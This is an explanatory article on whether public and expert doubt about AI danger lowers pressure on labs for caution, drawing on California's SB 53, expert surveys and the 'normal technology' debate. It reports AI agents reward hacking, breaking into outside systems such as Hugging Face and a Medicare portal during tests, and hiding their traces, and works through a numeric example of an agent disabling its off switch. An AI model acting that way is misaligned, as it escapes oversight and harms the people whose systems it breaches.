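# Public and expert skepticism about AI danger and its effect on pressure for caution in AI labs

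## The claim that doubt about AI danger weakens pressure on labs

Skepticism about AI danger is the view that serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely, or that other problems deserve attention first. Many members of the public and many AI researchers hold this view. Some people who worry about AI argue that when few people think AI is dangerous, the companies that build it face less outside pressure and so take fewer precautions. This claim is hard to test because it involves how private opinion affects politics, and how politics affects decisions inside a small number of firms.

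### Labs, models and the harms people fear

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. That level rises every few months, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train and refine it. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law covers roughly five to eight companies, according to the Brookings explainer *What is California's AI safety law*.

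The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sorts the feared harms into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern the first two. Malicious use means that a person uses a model to help do harm, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or to learn the laboratory steps for making a biological weapon. A malfunction is a failure to work as the developer or user intended, and it can be as ordinary as an invented fact or flawed code. The most feared malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

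That worry starts from a familiar engineering problem. Developers train a model by rewarding something they can measure, and the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the job. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a largely skeptical commentary, gives the example of an agent that learned to play a racing game for points and went in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. The error was harmless in a game, but worried researchers expect the same kind of error to be much harder to correct in a system more capable than its makers, since staying switched on and controlling its surroundings would help such a system with almost any goal. The commentary accepts that the problem is real but argues that there is plenty of time to solve it.

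Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. By September, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The journalist Peter Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that specialists disagree about whether those break-ins were early signs of a catastrophe or a faster version of ordinary hacking.

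Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, though definitions differ on how large. California sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Extinction risk is the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Someone can expect an incident that crosses California's threshold within a few years and still think the idea of extinction is absurd.

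People in the field often state their views as a "p(doom)", an informal name for one person's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), puts it above 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put his figure below 0.01%. These estimates aren't directly comparable, since Hubinger's covers literal extinction within ten years, while Amodei's has no date and leaves "badly" undefined. Axios adds that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody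 outside would accept those odds from a plane or a drug.

### Caution, accountability and pressure

Caution here means steps a lab takes to reduce danger even though they require time or money, such as longer testing, a delayed release or spending on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Accountability means that a lab must answer for its conduct to someone who can penalize it or make it change course. A lab can have one without the other, since it may be careful when nobody is checking or do the bare minimum under a regulator.

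Brookings notes that before the California law, frontier labs answered largely to their own voluntary commitments. The law requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out which safeguards it will use for which model abilities. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who disclose catastrophic dangers, forbids materially false statements about those dangers, and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties. But each lab still writes its own framework, so it has a good deal of freedom over how much care to promise.

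Law is only one source of external pressure, meaning penalties that people outside a lab's management can impose for careless conduct. Courts can award damages, customers can leave, investors can sell, and staff can resign in ways that draw press coverage.

### From fringe worry to public issue

Concern about AI danger predates today's AI labs. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. According to *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, the modern case for treating this as a danger came from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, and the technology industry took an interest only later. Most AI researchers remained unconvinced through the 2000s. An expert panel that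 the main American association of AI researchers convened in 2009 found "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control, as quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021). Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers warned of superintelligent machines in 2014. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly likened such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

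The dispute became mainstream in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments and hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments made AI safety central to international meetings in 2023 and 2024, then shifted their focus away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. The question reached a mass audience in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a post that accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" and has since been viewed more than 110 million times.

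### The argument in four premises

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger extreme, gave a short version of the argument in 2021. Misplaced skepticism, he wrote, reduces the resources that go to making AI safe, much as denial of climate change delayed governments. The comparison with climate explains what he has in mind, but it is an analogy and cannot show that the same thing has happened with AI. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises:

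1. Many researchers and much of the public doubt that advanced AI is seriously dangerous.
2. People who doubt the danger ask for fewer or weaker safety rules.
3. When few people ask insistently, governments, courts, customers, investors and staff impose little cost on careless labs.
4. Competing labs take less care when carelessness costs them little.

The conclusion is that doubt lowers caution.

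Premise 1 describes a state of opinion. The other three are links in a chain, and the chain can lose force at every link. Suppose that a 10% rise in doubt cuts the demand for rules by 5%, that this cuts the cost of carelessness by 2.5%, and that labs respond by cutting caution by 1.25%. (The figures are invented for illustration.) Each link has then passed on half of what reached it, and an eighth of the original change arrives at the labs. In symbols, if D is doubt, R the demand for rules, K the cost of carelessness and C caution, then

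dC/dD = (dR/dD) × (dK/dR) × (dC/dK).

The argument works only if the first factor is negative and the other two are positive. If any one of them is close to zero, doubt has almost no effect on caution by this route, however strong the other two are.

### What could refute each premise

Surveys can test the premise that doubt about AI danger is widespread. The premise is false if representative samples of researchers and the public give serious harm a substantial probability and a high priority. Probability and priority are separate questions, since a person may think a catastrophe quite possible and still rank it below rent and health care. Asking only whether people are worried will miss this difference. Expert surveys are also at risk of non-response bias, which arises when the researchers who answer differ in opinion from those who do not.

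The claim that doubters want weaker rules links two opinions. It could be tested by asking the same people about both or, better, by running experiments that shift some people's beliefs about the danger and checking whether their demands shift too. There are reasons to expect exceptions. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and suggested better security practices as a more attainable place to start. People can want better security without thinking that an AI catastrophe is likely. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) also lists the objection that regulation will solve the problem. People who are unworried for that reason are counting on rules, so they have grounds to support them.

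There is a small gap between the second and third premises. Doubters might want weaker rules while a large majority still wants strong ones, but only mildly. The third premise is about whether people insist on strong rules, which depends on how much the issue matters to them when they vote, buy or choose an employer. This is a broadly political claim, and the evidence for or against it comes from cases. Costly rules that arrived without much public demand would count against it. So would strong demand that produced no rules, since a lack of demand could then hardly explain a lack of rules. The California law is hard to classify. The governor signed it in September 2025, a year before extinction became a mass issue, so a legislature can evidently act without public alarm on that scale. But the California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily,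 and a law that makes existing practice compulsory may add little cost for the labs that were following it.

The last premise is that labs take less care when carelessness does them little harm. Economists can use models to work out when competition would have this effect, but testing whether it does requires evidence of how real labs behave. Bengio and colleagues use "race to the bottom" to mean that competition drives actors to keep reducing safety precautions to gain an advantage, and they warn that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. It would be evidence against the premise if labs kept paying for precautions that their rivals skipped and that nobody outside could force them to take. The biological safeguards of 2025 resemble such a case, but even a voluntary step may be a response to pressure if managers fear a lawsuit, angry staff or a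 future law. To refute the premise, a case would have to exclude those motives, and managers' own explanations are weak evidence that the motives were absent.

Doubt about AI danger and carelessness may go together without one causing the other. Yampolskiy argues that researchers and executives whose careers depend on unobstructed AI development find it hard to accept that their product might be unsafe, and that they fear a "safety overhead" that would slow them down against competitors. On this account, commercial interest produces both the doubt and the carelessness, and persuading the wider public would not change that interest. People who study AI danger for a living can be suspected of a similar bias, because their funding depends on others taking the danger seriously.

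### Rival claims

The doubters may be right. In a 2023 commentary, the Carnegie Endowment described AI as arguably an incremental step in a decades-long trend, the growing role of math and data in modern life. It argued that discoveries credited to AI had relied on scientists who recast old problems in forms the software could handle. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. That assessment has held up badly, since by September 2026 Axios was describing breathtaking leaps in AI's ability to accelerate such research. In 2025, Brookings welcomed policymakers' retreat from existential risk because attention and money were limited and other AI harms were more urgent. That argument depends less on forecasts of AI progress, though it weakens as the feared systems come nearer.

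If the doubters are right, the conclusion would matter much less even if all four premises were true, because labs would be skipping precautions against something that was not going to happen. Skipping them would still do some harm, since the testing and security that guard against loss of control also help against thieves and terrorists.

A more cynical view is that alarm helps the labs. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying the product is very powerful, which may please investors. When Hubinger gave his estimate in public, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares, many people cast it as either a blunder or "fear marketing", according to Axios. If the cynics are right, alarm brings in money and reduces the pressure that the third premise expects it to increase. The labs did not invent the danger to sell anything, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were raising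 it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, but they could still profit from repeating it. Another version of the cynical view is that frightened legislators write rules only big companies can afford. California's law offers little support for this, since its heaviest duties apply only to the big companies.

Belief in the danger may itself drive labs to race. This last rival account is the most uncomfortable for people who want more caution. Someone convinced that superhuman AI is coming, and that careless people might build it first, has a reason to build it before they do. Hall remarks that Hubinger's warning came from a senior researcher at a company racing to build the systems he fears. This account is compatible with every link in the chain from public doubt to weak pressure, but it adds an opposing path, in which conviction inside a lab leads to speed. The same conviction may also lead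 a lab to spend more on safeguards, so a lab full of worried people could be faster than its competitors, more careful, or both.

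## Different kinds of doubt about AI danger and the reasons for them

The argument's first premise is that many people doubt AI is seriously dangerous, but these people hold very different beliefs. Some expect AI to stay weak for decades, while others expect it to become very powerful and trust people to control it. Both groups might tell a pollster that the danger is exaggerated, yet want quite different things from the labs. The second premise, that doubters ask for weaker rules, could therefore be true of only some of them.

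### Sorting the doubters

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sorts about 35 objections to worrying about AI into six categories: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics (some people think humanity should make way for smarter beings), "biased" objections and miscellaneous. The catalog is useful, but Yampolskiy assumes the objections fail. He defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, but that consensus is mainly among AI safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose their field because they were already worried. The "biased" category includes the claim that most AI researchers are not worried, though a poll could check this. Yampolskiy also writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature and stay unconvinced, but anyone who accepts this has no way to recognize an informed skeptic.

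The longer 2023 survey by Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sorts doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". But it also distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from skeptics, who accept that AI poses some risks but doubt how large they are and want more research. This distinction holds whether or not the doubters are right. The most prominent critics of AI alarm in 2026 are skeptics by that definition.

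A more neutral way to sort doubters is by what they deny. Some think powerful AI is far off, so they may give it a low priority now even if they agree that it would be dangerous.

Others expect powerful AI but think it will be a tool without goals of its own, like a navigation system, so they consider loss of control unlikely. They may still think AI is dangerous, since criminals can use a tool to do harm. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) takes roughly this view and adds that AI systems still pose risks. People who see AI as a tool often also believe that a misbehaving system can always be switched off, but that is a separate claim. Someone can accept that an AI system might pursue goals nobody gave it and still expect an engineer to stop it before it does much harm.

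The claim that other harms matter more is a judgment about priority. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) uses an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal to argue that the real danger from AI is mundane. Korman adds that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse.

Some people think nobody can know the probability of catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in autumn 2026. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Hollis Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary of their exchange, reports that Alexander put the odds of AI killing everyone at 25–30% and that Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points". An unknown probability could still be high, so a person who says nobody can know the odds but acts as if they were zero needs a further argument, for example that governments should not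 act on dangers for which they have no direct evidence.

Other people doubt the danger because they distrust whoever is giving the warnings. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the industry has imposed. Few people can check the technical arguments, so most have to rely on testimony, and they have good reason to discount it when it comes from companies with something to sell. A lab's motives still have no bearing on whether its models would resist shutdown. People who distrust the labs this much may also be especially opposed to letting them operate without oversight.

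### Cases that are hard to classify

A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance but worry most about misinformation. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths, so this researcher is not a skeptic about the probability. Ranking misinformation first is consistent with that estimate only if the researcher also believes something else, such as that nobody can yet do anything useful about extinction. Alternatively, the 5% may be a polite guess that never guides any decision, in which case a survey that records it measures very little.

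A voter can think AI is overhyped and still want strict rules, because a weak and unreliable system can do plenty of damage if a hospital or a bank relies on it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) quotes an AI expert who doubts that neural networks can ever produce general intelligence but warns against putting one in direct control of a vehicle. The voter is skeptical about catastrophe and is a counterexample to the second premise.

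The views of Pinker and Alexander are hard to classify. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepts that the dangers of AI are real but warns that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. His long sequel, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), separates AI safety from AI doom. By Robbins' account, both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They would give very different answers to a survey about extinction but might give the same answers to one about regulation.

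### AI as a normal technology

The most developed skeptical position comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay of April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. The word "normal" caused enough confusion that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had to explain that it does not mean mundane or predictable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

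1. Better AI methods change society only after someone turns them into products and many organizations adopt those products, and each stage has its own speed limit.
2. Transformative effects will therefore take decades, which gives institutions time to adapt.
3. People and organizations will stay in control, and a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.
4. The right policy is therefore resilience, meaning the ability to absorb many kinds of harm. Drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

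Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, which limits what their argument can prove. Someone can accept their median as the best single forecast and still fear the worst tenth of possible outcomes, and the case for precaution usually rests on those outcomes.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects far faster change, disputes nearly every step of the essay's argument. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control is enough without alignment. Control here means limiting what an AI system can do whatever its aims, for instance by monitoring it and restricting its internet access. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the original essay is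 popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That is a guess about readers' motives and doesn't show that any of the four steps is wrong, just as suspicion of the labs doesn't settle whether their warnings are correct.

Events in 2026 are stronger evidence about some of these steps than others. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI methods are clearly advancing very fast, but this does not refute the claim about slow adoption, because a proof is correct whether or not any company has found a use for it.

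Hacking is a more serious problem for the argument that slow adoption protects against AI danger, because an AI agent can attack a hospital's network whether or not the hospital has adopted AI. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now say that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out autonomously, and that the evidence warrants urgent action.

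They also concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a lab is still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they think events support their expectation of gradual change, because misbehaving agents attracted wide notice while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is real evidence, but it comes only from the agents that people caught, so it would not include any that hid their traces well.

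In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping AI under control needed neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. A review on the law site Jotwell took their view to imply that new AI safety laws would be premature. By September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were calling control an unsolved problem. They wanted more research on it, legal liability for companies whose agents do harm, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They still reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, but they credit the AI safety community with keeping up useful pressure on the companies.

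### Tools and off switches

The off-switch argument is that people can turn off an AI system if it misbehaves, so its misbehavior cannot become a catastrophe. For this to work, someone must notice the problem in time, be able to stop every running copy, and be willing to do without the system. The system must also not prevent them from turning it off.

Yampolskiy replies that nobody can simply turn off computer viruses, which are crude compared with advanced AI. A virus survives because it has copied itself to machines that no single person controls. An AI system that could copy itself out of a lab would have the same advantage.

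The condition that the system must not interfere is hard to meet because of instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent earns 100 points for finishing a task, expects a 10% chance that someone will stop it first, and loses 2 points if it disables the off switch. It can expect an average of 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and 98 if it disables it. This result doesn't depend on the task or on any fear of death. Developers could reverse it by deducting enough points for tampering with the switch, and it doesn't apply to a system that never plans ahead in this way.

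Yann LeCun has made the best-known objection, which Yampolskiy quotes. LeCun says that evolution built the desire for control into humans, and that nobody has a reason to build it into machines. A robot that destroyed everything in its path to fetch coffee, he argues, would need engineers brilliant enough to make it and careless enough to leave out obvious safeguards. His point about engineers was reasonable, but in 2026 very capable engineers did leave out known safeguards. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Kapoor and Narayanan judge that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known control methods would have prevented the incident.

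The claim that AI will remain a mere tool has also become harder to apply. Yampolskiy argues that the line between a tool and an agent is fuzzy and shifts as the tool gains abilities. For safety purposes, a system that works alone toward an assigned result and breaks into another company's computers on the way is acting as an agent, even if it has no goals in any deeper sense.

### Distance in time

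People who think powerful AI is many decades away often conclude that work on its dangers can wait. That follows only if the safety work will take less time than building the AI, and Yampolskiy points out that it may take more. If dangerous AI is T years away and learning to make it safe takes S years, the work has to start within T − S years. Nobody knows either number, but if T were 40 and S were 30, the work would have to start within ten years.

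The computer scientist Michael Littman, quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, offers a better version of the argument that safety work is premature. He says that proposing specific safety mechanisms for an AI that nobody yet understands is a bit like trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. On this account, early safety work might well be wasted because nobody knows how the AI will be designed, however soon it arrives. Researchers can now try out control methods on agents that misbehave in tests, so the argument no longer fully applies.

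Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also cite a reply to Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to the reply, the world is already devoting huge resources to building more capable AI, so a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. As of late 2026, AI is close to that standard or past it in mathematics. The Riemann proof is one example. Another is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which an internal OpenAI model recently solved, as Alexander (2026) notes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Biology and engineering are different because they depend on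 experiments that take time, and a proof is little evidence of how quickly AI will advance there. Still, anyone who puts AGI many decades away now has to explain why AI will take so much longer to reach that standard in the rest of science than it did in mathematics.

### Trends, ceilings and chains of ifs

Some doubters object mainly to extrapolation from past trends. One expert in Field's survey complained that the passage on AI danger they were given extrapolated naively from a set of data points. The expert wrote that the same reasoning, applied to Moore's law, would eventually give transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which ordinary notions of distance break down.

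Pinker's objection is more fundamental, since it implies that intelligence is not something that can have a trend. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker says doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

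Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually but sees no good argument that it will do so at today's level or just below the human one. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could not reliably add one trophy to two. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger successors would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. Alexander also argues that abilities rise together. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without specific training, and psychologists have found a similar general factor in people, rats and primates.

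The record on AI abilities favors Alexander. But someone who accepts every step of Alexander's reply still needs the premises about goals and control to conclude that more capable AI is dangerous. The title of an October interview with Narayanan, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), refers to this gap.

Pinker is also partly right, since AI abilities are uneven, as one would expect of a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others. But this is less comforting than it first appears, because a model can become expert at hacking while it is still poor at other jobs. A dangerous skill may therefore arrive well before the model's average ability would suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan say that underrating this unevenness led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve at things like hacking.

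Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, argues in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes that every doomsday scenario is a long sequence of ifs, and if any one of them fails there is no apocalypse. Five steps that are each 50% likely have a combined probability of only 3%, but at 90% each the combined probability is 59%, so the number of steps matters less than how likely each one is. The argument also covers only one scenario at a time. If there were ten independent scenarios at 3% each, the chance that at least one happened would be about 26%. Real scenarios share steps, which would lower that figure somewhat.

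### What Field found among AI experts

Field surveyed experts to learn which of these beliefs they hold and which go together. He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students and the fellows of an AI safety program in Cambridge. About 10%, or 111 people, responded. Roughly two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements that Field had distilled from 42 interviews with AI experts. The last three columns below give each group's average rating on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

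| Statement, shortened | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
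| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The ninth statement, that some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about, had 57% agreement and little connection with the other statements.

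The other answers form two clusters. People who called catastrophic risks overstated also tended to think that AIs would be tools and that people could turn them off, and they wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". People with the opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", tended to expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and to be concerned about catastrophe.

The clusters are looser than their labels suggest. If 77% think researchers should be concerned (Field's abstract gives 78%) and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least 20% must think both, assuming the same people answered both questions. A person can consistently believe that a danger deserves professional attention and that the people warning most loudly about it exaggerate. The researcher with the 5% estimate holds roughly this view.

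Field acknowledges that experts who already cared about AI safety were probably more likely to answer, so the sample may overstate concern. The results for separate groups call for extra caution. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain technical terms, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term at least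 fairly well, 15% thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the research better would reduce doubt. But the evidence is thin. Among the 111 respondents, those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23 (95% confidence interval about −0.40 to −0.05). Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, though familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

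The causation could also run the other way, and people may not know the vocabulary because they doubt the danger. People who think the danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Similarly, most people who doubt astrology could not define a trine.

Selection into safety work could produce the same pattern. Worried people become safety researchers and learn safety terms on the job, and Field found most of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship. They made up 9% of the sample. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's five-step familiarity scale, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Given how strongly safety researchers rejected the "overstated" statement, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. The two-point gap and the standard deviation are assumptions,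 but the example shows how much a small group could affect the correlation.

People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of these experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. A skeptic could equally say that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine-learning concepts. But neither doubt nor worry can safely be attributed to ignorance on this evidence, because not knowing a specialist term is fairly ordinary. More than 40% of the experts were also unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool of machine learning.

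Field's reading experiment comes closer to testing causation because it assigned the readings at random. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading one of four short passages. These were a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about future technologies, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress, and a *Wired* news story that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and respondents reacted in much the same way to all four passages, even though the passages differed sharply. Russell's passage was the best received.

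If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, one might expect a clear explanation from a leading researcher to shift opinion at least a little. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage. The readings also took less than five minutes. A better test would assign some skeptical researchers to a proper course on AI safety and others to a course on something else, then ask both groups the same questions several months later.

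## How much danger AI researchers and forecasters expect

Field asked experts how far they agreed with statements about AI danger, which doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. Larger surveys have asked researchers and forecasters for probabilities. Typical answers range from below 1% to 25%, depending on the group surveyed and the outcome described. The premise that many researchers doubt the danger may therefore be true only for some groups and outcomes.

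### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. In 2023, it emailed everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered each $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded that October, or 15% of those with working addresses.

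All respondents imagined a world with "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Near the end of the survey, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random.

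| Question, shortened | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

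The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large probabilities. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the respondents who considered loss of control gave higher numbers. The two averages differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 round produced the same pattern. Describing a specific mechanism probably makes an outcome seem more likely by making it easier to imagine. The numbers are also rough impressions, and a respondent who wrote 5% may have meant little more than that the outcome was unlikely but couldn't be ruled out.

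News reports often oversimplify the result as a 5% chance of extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for humanity permanently losing power. Some respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster, and Grace finds it common for AI researchers to express more concern about other issues than about extinction.

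About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The survey is now dated. In 2023 its respondents expected that AI would take 27 years to become able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Two Millennium Prize problems were solved within about three years. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported, and an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Alexander noted. Respondents who misjudged the pace of AI by this much may since have changed their minds about its danger, in either direction. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still said the results were coming soon.

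Opinion seems to have shifted toward slowing AI development. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys used different questions, so part of the difference may come from the wording or from who answered.

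### What researchers worry about first

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by topic. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, alignment and control in 4.0%, and hype in 5.1%. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

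The shares for all the topics add up to about 137%, so many answers must have covered more than one. Very few people mentioned extinction, even though they could name more than one worry. But only 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them.

Karanam presents the result as a corrective to media hype about extinction. It is good evidence that extinction isn't the main worry of most AI researchers, but it reveals very little about how likely they think extinction is, because the UCL team didn't ask for a probability. The AI Impacts question was about probability and left priorities out. The same group of researchers could therefore give a median estimate of 5% even if only 3% of them were most worried about extinction.

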